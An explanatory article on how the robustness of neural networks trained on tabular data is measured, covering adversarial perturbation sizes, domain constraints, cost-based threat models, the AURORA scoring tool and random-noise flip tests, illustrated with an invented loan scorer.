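# Measuring the robustness of neural networks on tabular data

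## What it means for a network to be sensitive to its inputs

In tabular data, each row describes one case (a loan applicant, a card payment, a patient, a connection on a computer network) and each column holds one feature of that case, with its own meaning, unit and type. Banks, hospitals and security teams train neural networks on such tables to sort new rows into classes, such as fraudulent or legitimate. A network is sensitive to its inputs when a small change in the feature values, called a perturbation, produces a large change in its output. Robustness is the opposite property. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a fraud detector that catches a fraudulent payment of 100 euros but misses the same payment at 101 euros.

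Interest in the subject grew out of image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make accurate image classifiers err by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". Researchers had already been fooling linear spam filters since 2004 with a few well-chosen changes to an email's text, so *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls it a misconception to date the field from the 2013 finding, as many later papers do. A filter that counts words works on something quite close to a table, so the spam filter research is arguably more relevant to tabular data than the image research is.

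Research under the heading of tabular data came later. The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues counts papers by year from 2018, and its earliest study attacked detectors of network intrusions. The review credits *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) with the first treatment of tables in general, though it also lists a second general attack from the same year. Publications peaked in 2021 and then levelled off. The review kept only papers that propose a new attack, 53 in total. For comparison, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for image classifiers, cites a count of more than 3,000 papers on all adversarial examples.

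### From a row to a decision

A numerical feature, such as income, takes values on a scale. A categorical feature, such as housing status, takes one value from a list, and subtracting one value from another is meaningless. Tables often contain both types, as the survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) notes. Because a network can only multiply and add, categorical values must first be converted to numbers, usually by one-hot encoding. *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data* (2024) defines this encoding as a vector with one place per category, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0s elsewhere. If the options are "owns", "rents" and "lives with family", a tenant's housing status is encoded as (0, 1, 0).

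Numerical features come in different units, and most pipelines rescale them. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2021), in *Tabular Data*, standardise theirs to zero mean and unit variance, with statistics from the training rows. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average, whether the column held dollars or years. (The choice of scale also affects which changes count as small.)

In a feed-forward network, values pass through layers in sequence from input to output, without loops. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) concentrate on the most widely used of these functions, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Networks for tabular data can be small.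 In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) classify heart patients using a network with 28 inputs and hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. A loan network in *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) has 47 inputs after one-hot encoding and hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units.

The last layer produces a continuous score, and a decision threshold turns that score into a class. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) uses scores between 0 and 1 and assigns the positive class to scores above 1/2. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) sets the threshold at 0.

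An invented loan scorer, small enough to work out by hand, follows the threshold-at-zero convention and will serve as a running example. It has two standardised inputs: income x1, where one unit is $40,000, and the debt ratio x2 (debt payments as a share of income), where one unit is 10 percentage points. Two hidden units feed the score:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.6)

score = h1 − h2

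The lender grants the loan if the score is above 0. The applicant has x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.2, so her income is $24,000 above average and her debt ratio is 2 points above average. That gives h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 0.2. The score is 0.2, so she gets the loan.

### Accuracy, moved scores and flipped decisions

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test rows that a network classifies correctly. It does not measure how the network classifies inputs very close to those rows. Simonetto and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the same lending data, and their clean accuracies ranged from 66.4% to 69.5%. They then ran an attack, an algorithm that searches for a perturbation that makes the model err, against each network with the same budget (the largest perturbation allowed). Accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to 53.6%, and the network with the highest accuracy under attack had the lowest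 clean accuracy.

In the image results, a more accurate classifier was also more sensitive to changes in its input. Szegedy and colleagues built several classifiers for handwritten digits. One, a linear model with very heavy regularisation, misread 20% of the test digits, while a network with two hidden layers misread only 1.64%. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, making every training image come out wrong took an average pixel change of 0.14 for the linear model and only 0.058 for the network. This does not make the linear model preferable. Levene and Harris argue that measuring robustness makes no sense when a model does not fit its data to begin with. A scorer that refuses every applicant, for example, is perfectly robust because its output never changes.

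Sensitivity can mean that a change in the inputs changes the network's score, or that it changes the decision, which is called a flip. Suppose the applicant's income falls by $2,400 and her debt ratio rises by 0.8 points, which puts her at (0.54, 0.28). Her score drops by four fifths, from 0.2 to 0.04, but she still gets the loan because the score stays above the lender's threshold. If the lender required a score above 0.1, the same change would flip the decision, even though the network is the same. Biggio and colleagues note that a slight adjustment of the threshold undoes an attack that only just crosses it, so a sensible attacker pushes the score well past it.

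Under noise, Levene and Harris compute the mean squared difference between the network's output and the true answer, and between its outputs before and after the perturbation. The second measure needs no true answer, and neither does counting flips, the cases where a perturbation changes the network's decision. When there are only two classes, a flip corrects the decision on any row the network had misclassified, so a flip is not necessarily an error.

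### The size of a change

To call a perturbation small, a tester needs a distance. Write δ for the list of changes to the features, one entry per feature. The common distances are the L1, L2 and L∞ norms of δ:

- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ1| + |δ2| + … + |δn|.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of δ1² + δ2² + … + δn².
- L∞ is the largest single absolute change.

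Carlini and Wagner also use L0, the number of features that changed. The applicant's move to (0.54, 0.28) is δ = (−0.06, 0.08), with an L1 size of 0.14, an L2 size of 0.10 and an L∞ size of 0.08.

The L∞ norm of a perturbation δ is at most its L2 norm, which is at most its L1 norm, so the same budget ε allows the widest range of perturbations under L∞. The gap grows with the number of features, because an L∞ budget lets every feature change by the full ε at once. With 47 inputs that can all change, an L∞ budget of 0.1 permits an L2 distance of about 0.69. A claim of robustness "at ε = 0.1" is therefore incomplete without the norm.

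The flip distance of a row is the size of the smallest allowed perturbation that flips its decision. For the loan scorer, simple arithmetic is enough to find it.

| Change to the applicant | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Score | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | granted |
| Debt ratio up 1 point | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | refused |
| Income down $8,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | granted |
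| Income down $16,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refused |

A rise of 0.1 in x2, one percentage point of debt ratio, is enough to lose her the loan. If the debt ratio stays fixed, income has to fall by 0.4, or $16,000, to do the same. (In life a loss of income would push the ratio up too, unless the debt shrank with it; the example ignores this.)

The first $8,000 of the fall in income does not change the score. Around the applicant's position both hidden units are active, and the score is (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 0.6), which simplifies to 0.6 − 2·x2, so income cancels out. The local gradient, the list of slopes of the score with respect to each input, is therefore 0 for income and −2 for the debt ratio. Below x1 = 0.4, the second unit switches off, the score becomes x1 − x2, and each further dollar of lost income lowers it. Someone who looked only at the gradient would wrongly conclude that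 income is irrelevant to this applicant, because a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a row, and in a ReLU network the formula can change a short distance away.

Checking the remaining cases shows that the lender grants the loan exactly when x2 is below both 0.3 and x1. The shortest way out of that region from (0.6, 0.2) is to increase x2 to 0.3, so the applicant's flip distance is 0.1. This distance is the same in L1, L2 and L∞ because only one feature changes.

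### Three questions a test can ask

A tester might want to know how often typical noise, such as a rounding error or a mistyped figure, would flip the decision on the applicant. This probability depends on what noise the tester assumes. Another tester might ask for the flip distance, the size of the smallest change that flips the decision. A third might ask for a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated limit flips it. For example, if neither of this applicant's features moves by as much as 0.1, then x2 stays below 0.3 and x1 stays above 0.5, so the lender still grants the loan.

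Nobody can read off the flip distance this way on a network of realistic size, so testers bound it from above and below. As Carlini and Wagner explain, a successful attack gives an upper bound on robustness and a proof gives a lower bound. The upper bound can be very loose. A tester who varied only the applicant's income would report a flip at 0.4, four times the true distance. Carlini and Wagner demonstrated the problem on defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their own stronger attacks succeeded every time, which showed that small changes could still flip the defended networks' predictions and that the earlier attacks had missed them.

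Random noise and worst-case search can give very different estimates of how sensitive a network is. Szegedy and colleagues made the accurate digit classifier described above misclassify every training image, using changes with an average distortion of 0.058. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger disturbance, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Changes that flip the prediction exist near almost every image, but they occupy so little of the surrounding space that random sampling rarely finds them.

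The appropriate measure of robustness depends on where the perturbations come from. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) starts from the strict definition, under which the network must give the same label to every input within a fixed radius of x, and argues that where there is no adversary, only pairs of inputs likely to occur in the real world matter. It instead proposes guaranteeing that a random pair of nearby inputs violates robustness with at most a small stated probability. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018) point out that a probability is informative even when violations exist, whereas formal verification can then only report that the property fails. However, when their method finds no violation, it gives a statistical estimate that there is none, not a proof. This seems acceptable for a lender worried about typing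 errors, but it is much weaker protection against an applicant who can try one set of figures after another.

### Robust accuracy

To describe a network's robustness over a whole test set, researchers mostly report robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define as the fraction of data points that the classifier gets right under every perturbation in the allowed set. Computing it exactly is generally infeasible. The problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network with an Lp budget, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Papers therefore use the name for the share of test rows still classified correctly after a particular attack with a particular budget, which can only overstate the true value. Certificates give a figure that can only understate it, often by a wide margin when the network was not trained for certification.

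Papers also differ in which rows they count. Many report an attack success rate alongside robust accuracy, and Dyrmishi and colleagues note that the two add up to 1 only if the attack starts exclusively from rows the model classified correctly. If a network classifies 90 of 100 test rows correctly and an attack flips 27 of those 90, robust accuracy over the full test set is 63%, while the success rate over the attacked rows is 30%. Subtracting the success rate from 1 gives 70%, which overstates the network's robustness.

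Simonetto and colleagues attack only correctly classified rows from the class that matters most to the defender (rejected loans, in their lending data), and they count an attack as failed if the changed row breaks the data set's rules. This test suits a lender who fears being tricked into bad loans, but it would leave out the invented applicant who qualifies and then loses her loan over one point of debt ratio.

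## What counts as a small change in a table

The applicant's flip distance of 0.1 depends on the units chosen for income and debt ratio. Image researchers seldom have to defend such a choice, because every pixel records the same kind of quantity, commonly on a scale from 0 to 255. A limit of a few brightness levels means the same thing anywhere in the picture, and slightly altering the pixels still produces a valid picture. In a table, a single limit ε has to cover different kinds of features, such as salary, age and marital status in an example from Kireev and colleagues, and some altered rows describe cases that could never occur.

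### The same budget on different scales

Take a column of incomes that runs from $0 to $2 million, with a standard deviation of $40,000. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so $0 becomes 0 and $2 million becomes 1. Quantile scaling replaces each income with the share of rows below it. A budget of ε = 0.1 then permits very different changes:

| Scaling of the income column | One unit | ε = 0.1 |
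|---|---|---|
| Min-max | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Standard deviations | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Quantiles | the whole ranking, poorest to richest | ten percentile points |

The min-max figure hangs on one row, that of the highest earner. If a tester deletes it and the next-highest income is $500,000, ε = 0.1 shrinks to $50,000 for everybody. Under quantile scaling, the budget in dollars depends on where the applicant stands. If incomes followed a bell curve with this standard deviation, ten percentile points would be worth about $10,000 just above the median and about $24,000 between the 85th and 95th percentiles. (Real incomes have a long upper tail, which widens the gap.)

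*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang et al., 2025) compares attacks on 11 tables, with every numerical feature min-max scaled and budgets from 0.01 to 1. Under an L∞ budget of 1, an attack can move every feature from one end of its observed range to the other, so it can in effect replace the row with any other row in the data. A high success rate at that budget is little evidence that a model is sensitive to small changes.

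The scale also determines which feature the decision seems most sensitive to. The decision on the loan applicant flips if the debt ratio rises by one percentage point or income falls by $16,000. In standard deviations, these changes are 0.1 and 0.4, so the decision seems more sensitive to the debt ratio. On min-max scales, with the debt ratio running from 0% to 100%, they are 0.01 and 0.008, so the decision seems more sensitive to income, although the applicant and the lender's rule are the same.

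### What a change of category costs

Suppose housing status is one-hot encoded in the order own, rent, live with family. A tenant who moves in with her family goes from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). The perturbation is δ = (0, −1, 1), with an L1 size of 2, an L2 size of √2 (about 1.41) and an L∞ size of 1. All three sizes would be the same if she bought a house instead, switched from an Android phone to an iPhone, or had her diagnosis changed to a different one. This is because one-hot encoding holds no information about how similar two categories are.

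An L∞ budget below 1 therefore rules out every change of category, as does an L2 budget below √2. An attack that ignores the encoding can still change a tenant's (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0.9, 0.1) within an L∞ budget of 0.1, but the result matches no applicant. To allow one real change of category under L2, a tester has to raise the budget to √2, which also allows a change of about $57,000 in standardised incomes. If incomes are min-max scaled, that budget allows any income in the column, since the whole range is one unit long.

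Other encodings distort the size of a change in other ways. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) avoids numbering the categories 0, 1, 2 because this imposes an order they do not have. If "owns", "rents" and "lives with family" were numbered that way, moving from "owns" to "lives with family" would count as twice as large a change as moving from "owns" to "rents", only because of their positions in the list. Standardising the one-hot columns makes the size of a change depend on how rare the category is. A category that applies to 1% of rows has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so switching into it is a change of about 10 units in that column alone, compared with 2 units for a category that applies to half the rows.

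### Which altered rows can exist

A domain constraint is a rule that every valid row obeys. Some constraints apply to a single column, such as a limit on age that rules out a value of 200. Others link columns, such as the requirement that a person's age group match their age. A changed row is feasible if it obeys these constraints and alters only features that can be altered.

Researchers disagree on which features count as unalterable. In their 2024 paper, He and colleagues count both features that cannot change and features that an attack should leave alone for ethical reasons, such as gender or date of birth. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) instead classify features by whether the attacker can modify them. The two approaches treat age differently, for example. Nobody can change their age,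 but an applicant can lie about it on a form, and a lender testing for false statements would want to include that lie.

The lending data from the previous section, known as LCLD, shows how many rules an ordinary table can carry. It comes from the Lending Club, an American lending platform, and the task is to predict whether a borrower will repay or default. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 features as fixed because the lender controls them. They add a lower and an upper bound for each of the 47 encoded inputs, taken from the extremes in the training rows, which makes 94 bounds. (An applicant who earns more than anyone in the training data is infeasible by this standard, though she might well exist.) Ten further rules relate features to one another, three of them linear and seven non-linear. One is the standard formula for a loan instalment:

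I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

Here I is the monthly instalment, L the amount borrowed, R the interest rate per month and T the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months costs $332.14 a month. If an attack changes only the instalment column, lowering it to $300, the row describes a loan that no lender could issue. To pay about $300 a month, the applicant could borrow about $9,032, or extend the term to 41 months and pay $298.51. Either way, at least two columns must change together, by amounts that the formula fixes.

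Rules in the other data sets that Simonetto's group uses are of quite different kinds:

| Data | Rule | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | A packet has at most 1,500 bytes | bound on one feature |
| Network traffic | The attacker cannot reduce the number of connections | bound set by the original row |
| Web addresses | The host name is no longer than the whole address | linear relation |
| Web addresses | If "http" occurs, so does a slash | if-then |
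| Malicious software | The listed imports do not outnumber the stated total of imports | linear relation |

The 2021 framework has one small language for all such rules. A rule either compares two arithmetic expressions or requires a feature to take a value from a list. The words "and" and "or" join rules into longer ones. Expressions can refer to the original row as well as the changed one, which the rule about connections requires. Attack algorithms can use these rules to guide their search.

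In credit scoring, as *Tabular Bench* describes it, the applicant supplies some of the feature values and the lender's software computes others from them. An attacker may not know which features the software adds. If the changed row violates a relation that the lender monitors, the system rejects it.

Computed features can also make a decision easier to flip. Suppose the average income in the loan example is $56,000 and the average debt ratio is 18%. The applicant then earns $80,000 and pays $16,000 a year, or 20% of her income, toward debt. Earlier, with the debt ratio held fixed, her income had to fall by $16,000 before she lost the loan. If her payments are held fixed instead, a fall of about $3,810, to $76,190, raises the ratio to 21%, and the lender refuses her. That is less than a quarter of the earlier fall.

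### Distances made for tables

Most tests still use the plain norms by default, and researchers choose among them partly by feature type. Simonetto and colleagues describe the convention in the 2021 paper as L∞ for continuous features, L1 for binary features, and L2 for a mixture of the two. They use L2 because all four of their data sets mix feature types.

Ballet and colleagues weight the features instead. Their attack, LowProFool, gives each numerical feature an importance v, the absolute value of its correlation with the outcome. He and colleagues write the quantity it minimises as

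d(δ) = ‖δ ⊙ v‖p²

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The idea is that a human checker watches the features that matter most, so changes elsewhere attract less notice. If the debt ratio had an importance of 0.5 and income 0.1, the applicant's one-point rise in debt ratio would have a weighted length of 0.05 and the $16,000 fall in income 0.04, so the income change would count as the smaller one. The method handles numerical features only. It also makes any change to an uncorrelated feature free, however large, and a feature can have zero correlation with the outcome and still matter to a network, since correlation only picks up straight-line relationships.

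The 2024 paper by He and colleagues uses four measures of how small a change is. Proximity is a plain norm of the change. Sparsity is the number of altered features. Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the covariance matrix V to account for how features vary together. Sensitivity is the sum of the changes, each divided by its feature's standard deviation σ, so a change in a feature with a narrow spread counts for more.

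The table shows them applied to two changes of the same L2 size, assuming a correlation of −0.6 between income and debt ratio. The first is the change from the previous section, which lowered income by $2,400 and raised the debt ratio by 0.8 points. The second raises both.

| Measure | Formula | Income down, ratio up | Income up, ratio up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity (L2) | √(Σ δi²) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
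| Sparsity | number of nonzero δi | 2 | 2 |
| Deviation | √(δ V⁻¹ δᵀ) | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Sensitivity | Σ \|δi\| / σi | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The two changes differ only in deviation. People with lower incomes tend to have higher debt ratios in this invented table, so the first change follows that pattern and the second goes against it. Sensitivity equals the L1 norm here because the features are already in standard deviations. Sensitivity would still be 0.14 on min-max scaled data, so it is more useful than the L1 norm for comparing results across scales.

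Deviation measures how far a row has moved from where it started, so a row that was already unusual can become implausible with a small deviation. One-hot columns also complicate the calculation, because the columns of each categorical feature always sum to 1 and V has no inverse until the tester drops a column or substitutes an approximation.

He and colleagues list three more properties: not changing immutable features, staying within feasible values, and respecting the dependencies between features. They have no formulas for these and inspect individual examples instead. This seems a serious gap, because an attack can score well on all four formulas and still produce a record in which the instalment does not match the loan.

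### Whether a change must go unnoticed

All these measures are based on the goal of imperceptibility, which came from images. Kireev and colleagues argue that this goal is ill-defined for tables. Their example is a fraud detector that reads two features, the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. The detector catches a fraudster who sends $200 from an Android phone. If the fraudster changes the amount to $201, it is hard to say whether the change is perceptible, or what amount would make it so. It is even harder to say whether a switch to an iPhone would be perceptible.

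Their other objection is that imperceptibility may not matter even where someone can define it. If the fraudster raises the amount from $200 to $2,000 and the payment goes through, the bank loses ten times as much. Anybody comparing the two transactions would notice the difference, so a test limited to imperceptible changes would exclude it.

They propose to measure what a change costs the attacker. A cost function c(x, x′) assigns a price to turning row x into row x′, and the price is zero only if nothing changes. The attacker looks for a feasible x′ that flips the decision, subject to

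c(x, x′) ≤ ε

with ε now in dollars or hours of work. The function can put a price on a change of device without pretending that phones lie on a scale. Raising a value can cost more than lowering it, which no norm allows, and the costs of several changes can add up. The idea is older than the pixel norms. Kireev and colleagues trace it to early work on evading classifiers, and note that researchers largely dropped it after the discovery of adversarial images.

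Cost alone still treats a $200 fraud and a $2,000 fraud as equally worth attempting. The paper therefore introduces the gain g(x*) from a successful attack with row x*, and defines its utility as

u(x*) = g(x*) − c(x, x*)

An attacker goes ahead only if the utility, which is the gain minus the cost, is at least τ. Suppose the attacker needs a $300 iPhone and gains the full amount of any payment that goes through. The attacker would lose $100 on a $200 transaction and make $1,700 on a $2,000 one. A cost budget of $300 allows both attacks and a budget of $250 allows neither, while a utility test with τ = 0 allows only the profitable one. If the gain g(x) does not depend on how the attacker alters the row x, the utility test is equivalent to a cost budget that varies by row, ε(x) = g(x) − τ.

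A cost-based definition requires the cost of each change, which the defender usually does not know. Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound is enough, since a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. They also point out, fairly, that choosing ε for a norm requires the same kind of domain knowledge. But if the bound is very low, nearly every change falls within the attacker's budget and nearly every model fails. Cost also has no clear meaning when there is no attacker, as when a clerk types $2,000 instead of $200 by mistake.

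The argument for keeping imperceptibility is that people and other systems check rows before or after the model reads them. In the 2024 paper, He and colleagues show the same attack on a photograph of a koala and on a diabetes patient's record. The altered photograph looks like the original, but the changes to the record are easy to spot because a table has few features and a person can read each one. They conclude that attacks on tables should alter few features and avoid turning rows into outliers that a detector would flag. However, they did not show altered records to human checkers in any of their three experiments, so how much people notice remains an assumption.

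There is also a question of what a checker compares. Somebody looking at two versions of a record side by side can see that a value has moved. A fraud analyst normally sees only the transaction that arrived, and has no $200 original to hold against the $2,000. What might give the attacker away is a combination of values that looks odd by itself, and deviation from the data captures that better than proximity to an original nobody has seen. (A patient's record with a history of earlier values is another matter.)

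Kireev and colleagues would treat detection as another cost. The attacker estimates the chance of getting caught and subtracts the expected loss from the gain. With a 20% chance of detection and a loss of $2,000 if caught, the $1,700 attack is worth $1,300. This approach looks better when there is an attacker and someone can estimate the chance of detection, because it lets a large, conspicuous change succeed when the reward justifies the risk. Without such an estimate, a tester can at least compute the four measures from the data.

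### Whether the true label survives

In images, a small budget also keeps the correct label from changing. A cat whose pixels have shifted slightly is still a cat, so if the classifier stops calling it a cat, the new answer is wrong. Small changes to a row in a table often lack this guarantee. If a clerk mistypes a loan applicant's income, her ability to repay doesn't change, so a flipped decision is a mistake. But if she really loses $16,000 of income, refusing the loan may be correct. And a borrower who asks for $9,032 instead of $10,000 to lower the instalment may be more likely to repay.

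Kireev and colleagues drop the requirement that the true label stay the same. They require only that the changed row be feasible and within the attacker's budget, because they consider an attacker who meets those conditions and gets the desired decision a valid threat. In their view, testing only label-preserving changes would miss real attacks.

This works well for fraud, where a payment with a stolen card is fraudulent whatever the amount or the phone. It is less convincing for credit. An applicant who pays off debts in order to pass has changed what the lender wants to predict, so the lender would presumably want the decision to change too. But the paper's formula counts an attack as successful when the model's answer differs from the label of the original row, so it would count the changed decision as an error by the model. LCLD cannot settle such cases either, because it only has outcomes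 for the loans people actually took out, not for the altered versions.

### AURORA and its plausibility threshold

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, try to build realism into the score. Their open-source tool, AURORA, runs several attacks on a model, measures how far the altered rows moved, and discounts an attack's success if they moved implausibly far. It uses Euclidean (L2) distance after scaling for numerical features and Hamming distance for categorical ones. The Hamming distance is the number of encoded columns that differ, so one valid change of category counts as 2.

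The tool compares this distance with a threshold that it computes from the data:

threshold = 2C + Σ |median(Xj)|

where C is the number of categorical features and the sum runs over the numerical ones. Up to the threshold an attack keeps its full success rate. Beyond it the rate falls in a straight line, reaching a tenth of its value at twice the threshold, and then shrinks towards zero.

Changing all C categorical features gives a Hamming distance of exactly 2C. AURORA's threshold is never below 2C, because the medians enter it as absolute values. An attack on any table can therefore replace every category in a row without a discount, provided the numerical features move no further than the sum of the medians. German Credit, one of the data sets in the 2024 paper by He and colleagues, has 15 categorical features among its 20. The threshold there would be at least 30, so an applicant with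 15 new categories would count as a plausible variation on the original.

Something similar happened in the paper's case study, which tested CatBoost, an ensemble of decision trees rather than a neural network, on 1,000 rows of network traffic with two categorical and two numerical features. The attack was a version of HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions, modified to repair the encoding afterwards. It changed 42.9% of the predictions. The altered rows were at a distance of 4.0 from the originals, which is the distance assigned to changing both categorical features. This was below the threshold of 4.05, so the full 42.9% counted.

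Categorical and numerical changes also count toward the same limit, so an attack that changes no categories can use the entire 2C on numerical features. With two categorical features and income measured in standard deviations of $40,000, the attack can change an income by 4 standard deviations, or $160,000.

Medians are a strange choice for the numerical part because a median describes where a column lies, not how much it varies. On standardised columns, the medians tend to be close to zero and add little. On unscaled columns, they can dominate the threshold. Silva (2025) found this in *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* with an earlier version of the tool, when one column with a very large median raised the threshold to 1,277,308. An attack that did not repair the encoding produced impossible rows at a distance of 474, so its misclassification rate of 73% was not discounted.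 For a neural network trained on standardised data, the threshold was 12.08. The same attack altered rows by a distance of 459, and AURORA reduced its rate from 81% to 0.11%.

The tool penalizes invalid categories, such as two active values in one feature, but in the 2026 version the penalty applies only when the distance exceeds the threshold. An applicant encoded as nine tenths tenant, at a Hamming distance of 2, would therefore receive no penalty.

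To summarise a model's robustness, AURORA averages three percentages and subtracts the result from 100. They are the discounted success rate of attacks that aim for a particular class, the discounted share of predictions that changed, and the relative loss of accuracy. The authors label scores of 61 to 80 "robust" and scores up to 20 "not robust". The same CatBoost model received four different scores:

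| Attacks used | Average over attacks | Strongest attack for each measure |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to tables or repaired afterwards | 65 | 13 |
| Original versions, without repair | 83 | 73 |

The gap between 65 and 13 comes largely from averaging. One of the four attacks, ZOO, changed no predictions. By the figures in the paper, leaving it out would lower the average score from 65 to about 54 and move the model from "robust" to "moderately robust". Adding more ineffective attacks would raise the score above 65. The 13 is much harder to dismiss because it rests on A2PM, an attack designed for tables, which changed 89.2% of the predictions at a distance of 2.05, roughly one change of category per row.

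The scores in the bottom row are high because the discount removes nearly all the success of the unrepaired attacks. Silva and colleagues warn that someone who tests only with unsuitable attacks could mistake such a model for a robust one. The score of 73 would be even higher if the discount applied to all three percentages, but it excludes the loss of accuracy, which counts at its full 81%, including impossible rows.

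AURORA checks that each feature is validly encoded but leaves dependencies between features to future work. The row with a $10,000 loan and a $300 instalment would therefore pass as valid.

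## Random-noise tests

A tester can estimate how often ordinary errors would flip a decision by adding random errors to a row many times and comparing the outputs. The test doesn't need access to the network's weights or gradients, so it works on any model that returns a score. The main difficulty is choosing realistic errors.

### Running the test

The tester first chooses a noise model for each feature. For a continuous feature, this is usually Gaussian noise, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation set as a fraction of the feature's own. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, used a fraction of 5% on credit card data from Taiwan. They round whole-number features after adding the noise. Rounding removes any noise smaller than one half, so they had to enlarge the noise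 on those features to change their values. Values that leave the observed range go back to its nearest end.

Categorical features need a different method because numeric noise can't be added to a value like "rents". Scher and Trügler (2022) suggest a transition matrix in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*. The matrix lists the probability that each category stays the same or changes to each of the others. A tenant's housing status might stay "rents" with probability 0.97, become "lives with family" with probability 0.02 and become "owns" with probability 0.01. Someone who knows how often clerks tick the wrong box has to supply these probabilities.

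The tester then draws K perturbed copies of the row, runs the network on each, and records one or more of these:

- **Error:** the mean squared difference between the output and the true answer.
- **Score movement:** √((1/K) Σ (ŷk − ŷ)²), where ŷ is the output for the original row and ŷk the output for copy k.
- **Flip probability:** the share of copies on which the decision changes.

Flip probability is useful when nobody knows the true answer. Scher and Trügler give the example of an insurer whose model turns a customer down. If the customer objects, the insurer may be unable to tell whether the refusal was correct, but it can show how likely the decision was to change with slightly different inputs. It could also send refusals that are likely to flip to a human assessor beforehand.

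For the loan scorer, the flip probability follows from the normal distribution. The applicant at (0.6, 0.2) loses her loan if her debt ratio x2 reaches 0.3 or overtakes her income x1, and with small noise only the 0.3 limit matters. If each feature has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the flip probability is the chance of an error of at least 0.1 in x2:

| Noise σ per feature | In dollars and points | Score movement | Flip probability | Draws per expected flip |
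|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $2,000 and 0.5 points | 0.10 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 0.02 | $800 and 0.2 points | 0.04 | 3 in 10 million | 3.5 million |

Her flip distance is 0.1 in both rows. Cutting the noise by 60% also cuts the score movement by 60%, but makes flips about 80,000 times rarer. So a tester who doesn't know whether clerks' errors are nearer $800 or $2,000 can roughly estimate how far the score will move, but has almost no idea how often the decision will flip.

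### How many draws are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives the precision of an estimated flip probability. If p is the true probability and p̂ the share of flips in n independent draws, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side of the inequality to 0.05 gives n = ln(40) / (2t²). At 95% confidence, an estimate within ±0.01 needs about 18,400 draws, and one within ±0.001 needs about 1.84 million. The inequality covers the worst case, a flip probability near one half, so rarer flips need fewer draws for the same absolute precision.

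Prakash R and colleagues draw 100 copies of each row. That is plenty for an average over thousands of rows, but for a single row Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees the estimated flip probability to within about 14 percentage points. Pooling the copies of a thousand rows gives 100,000 draws but still covers only a thousand customers, and extra copies provide no information about customers missing from the test set.

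Often the test finds no flips. If the flip probability is p, the chance of seeing none in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. For the applicant with noise of 0.02, 10,000 draws would almost certainly show no flips, and the upper bound would be 0.03%, roughly a thousand times the true value. Among a million applicants like her, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 flipped decisions, while the true rate would mean fewer than one.

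### θ-robustness and robustness curves

Levene and Harris turn noisy error into a single number with a confidence level. Let MSE_ε be the network's mean squared error over the whole test set after noise ε with standard deviation σ. The network is θ-robust at significance level α if θ is the smallest value for which

P(MSE_ε ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α

They use α = 0.05, so the error on the noisy test set is at most θ 95% of the time. A lower θ means a more robust network. They estimate θ by Monte Carlo simulation, adding noise to the test set many times, computing the error each time and taking the 95th percentile of the results. With 1,000 repeats, θ would be the 950th smallest error.

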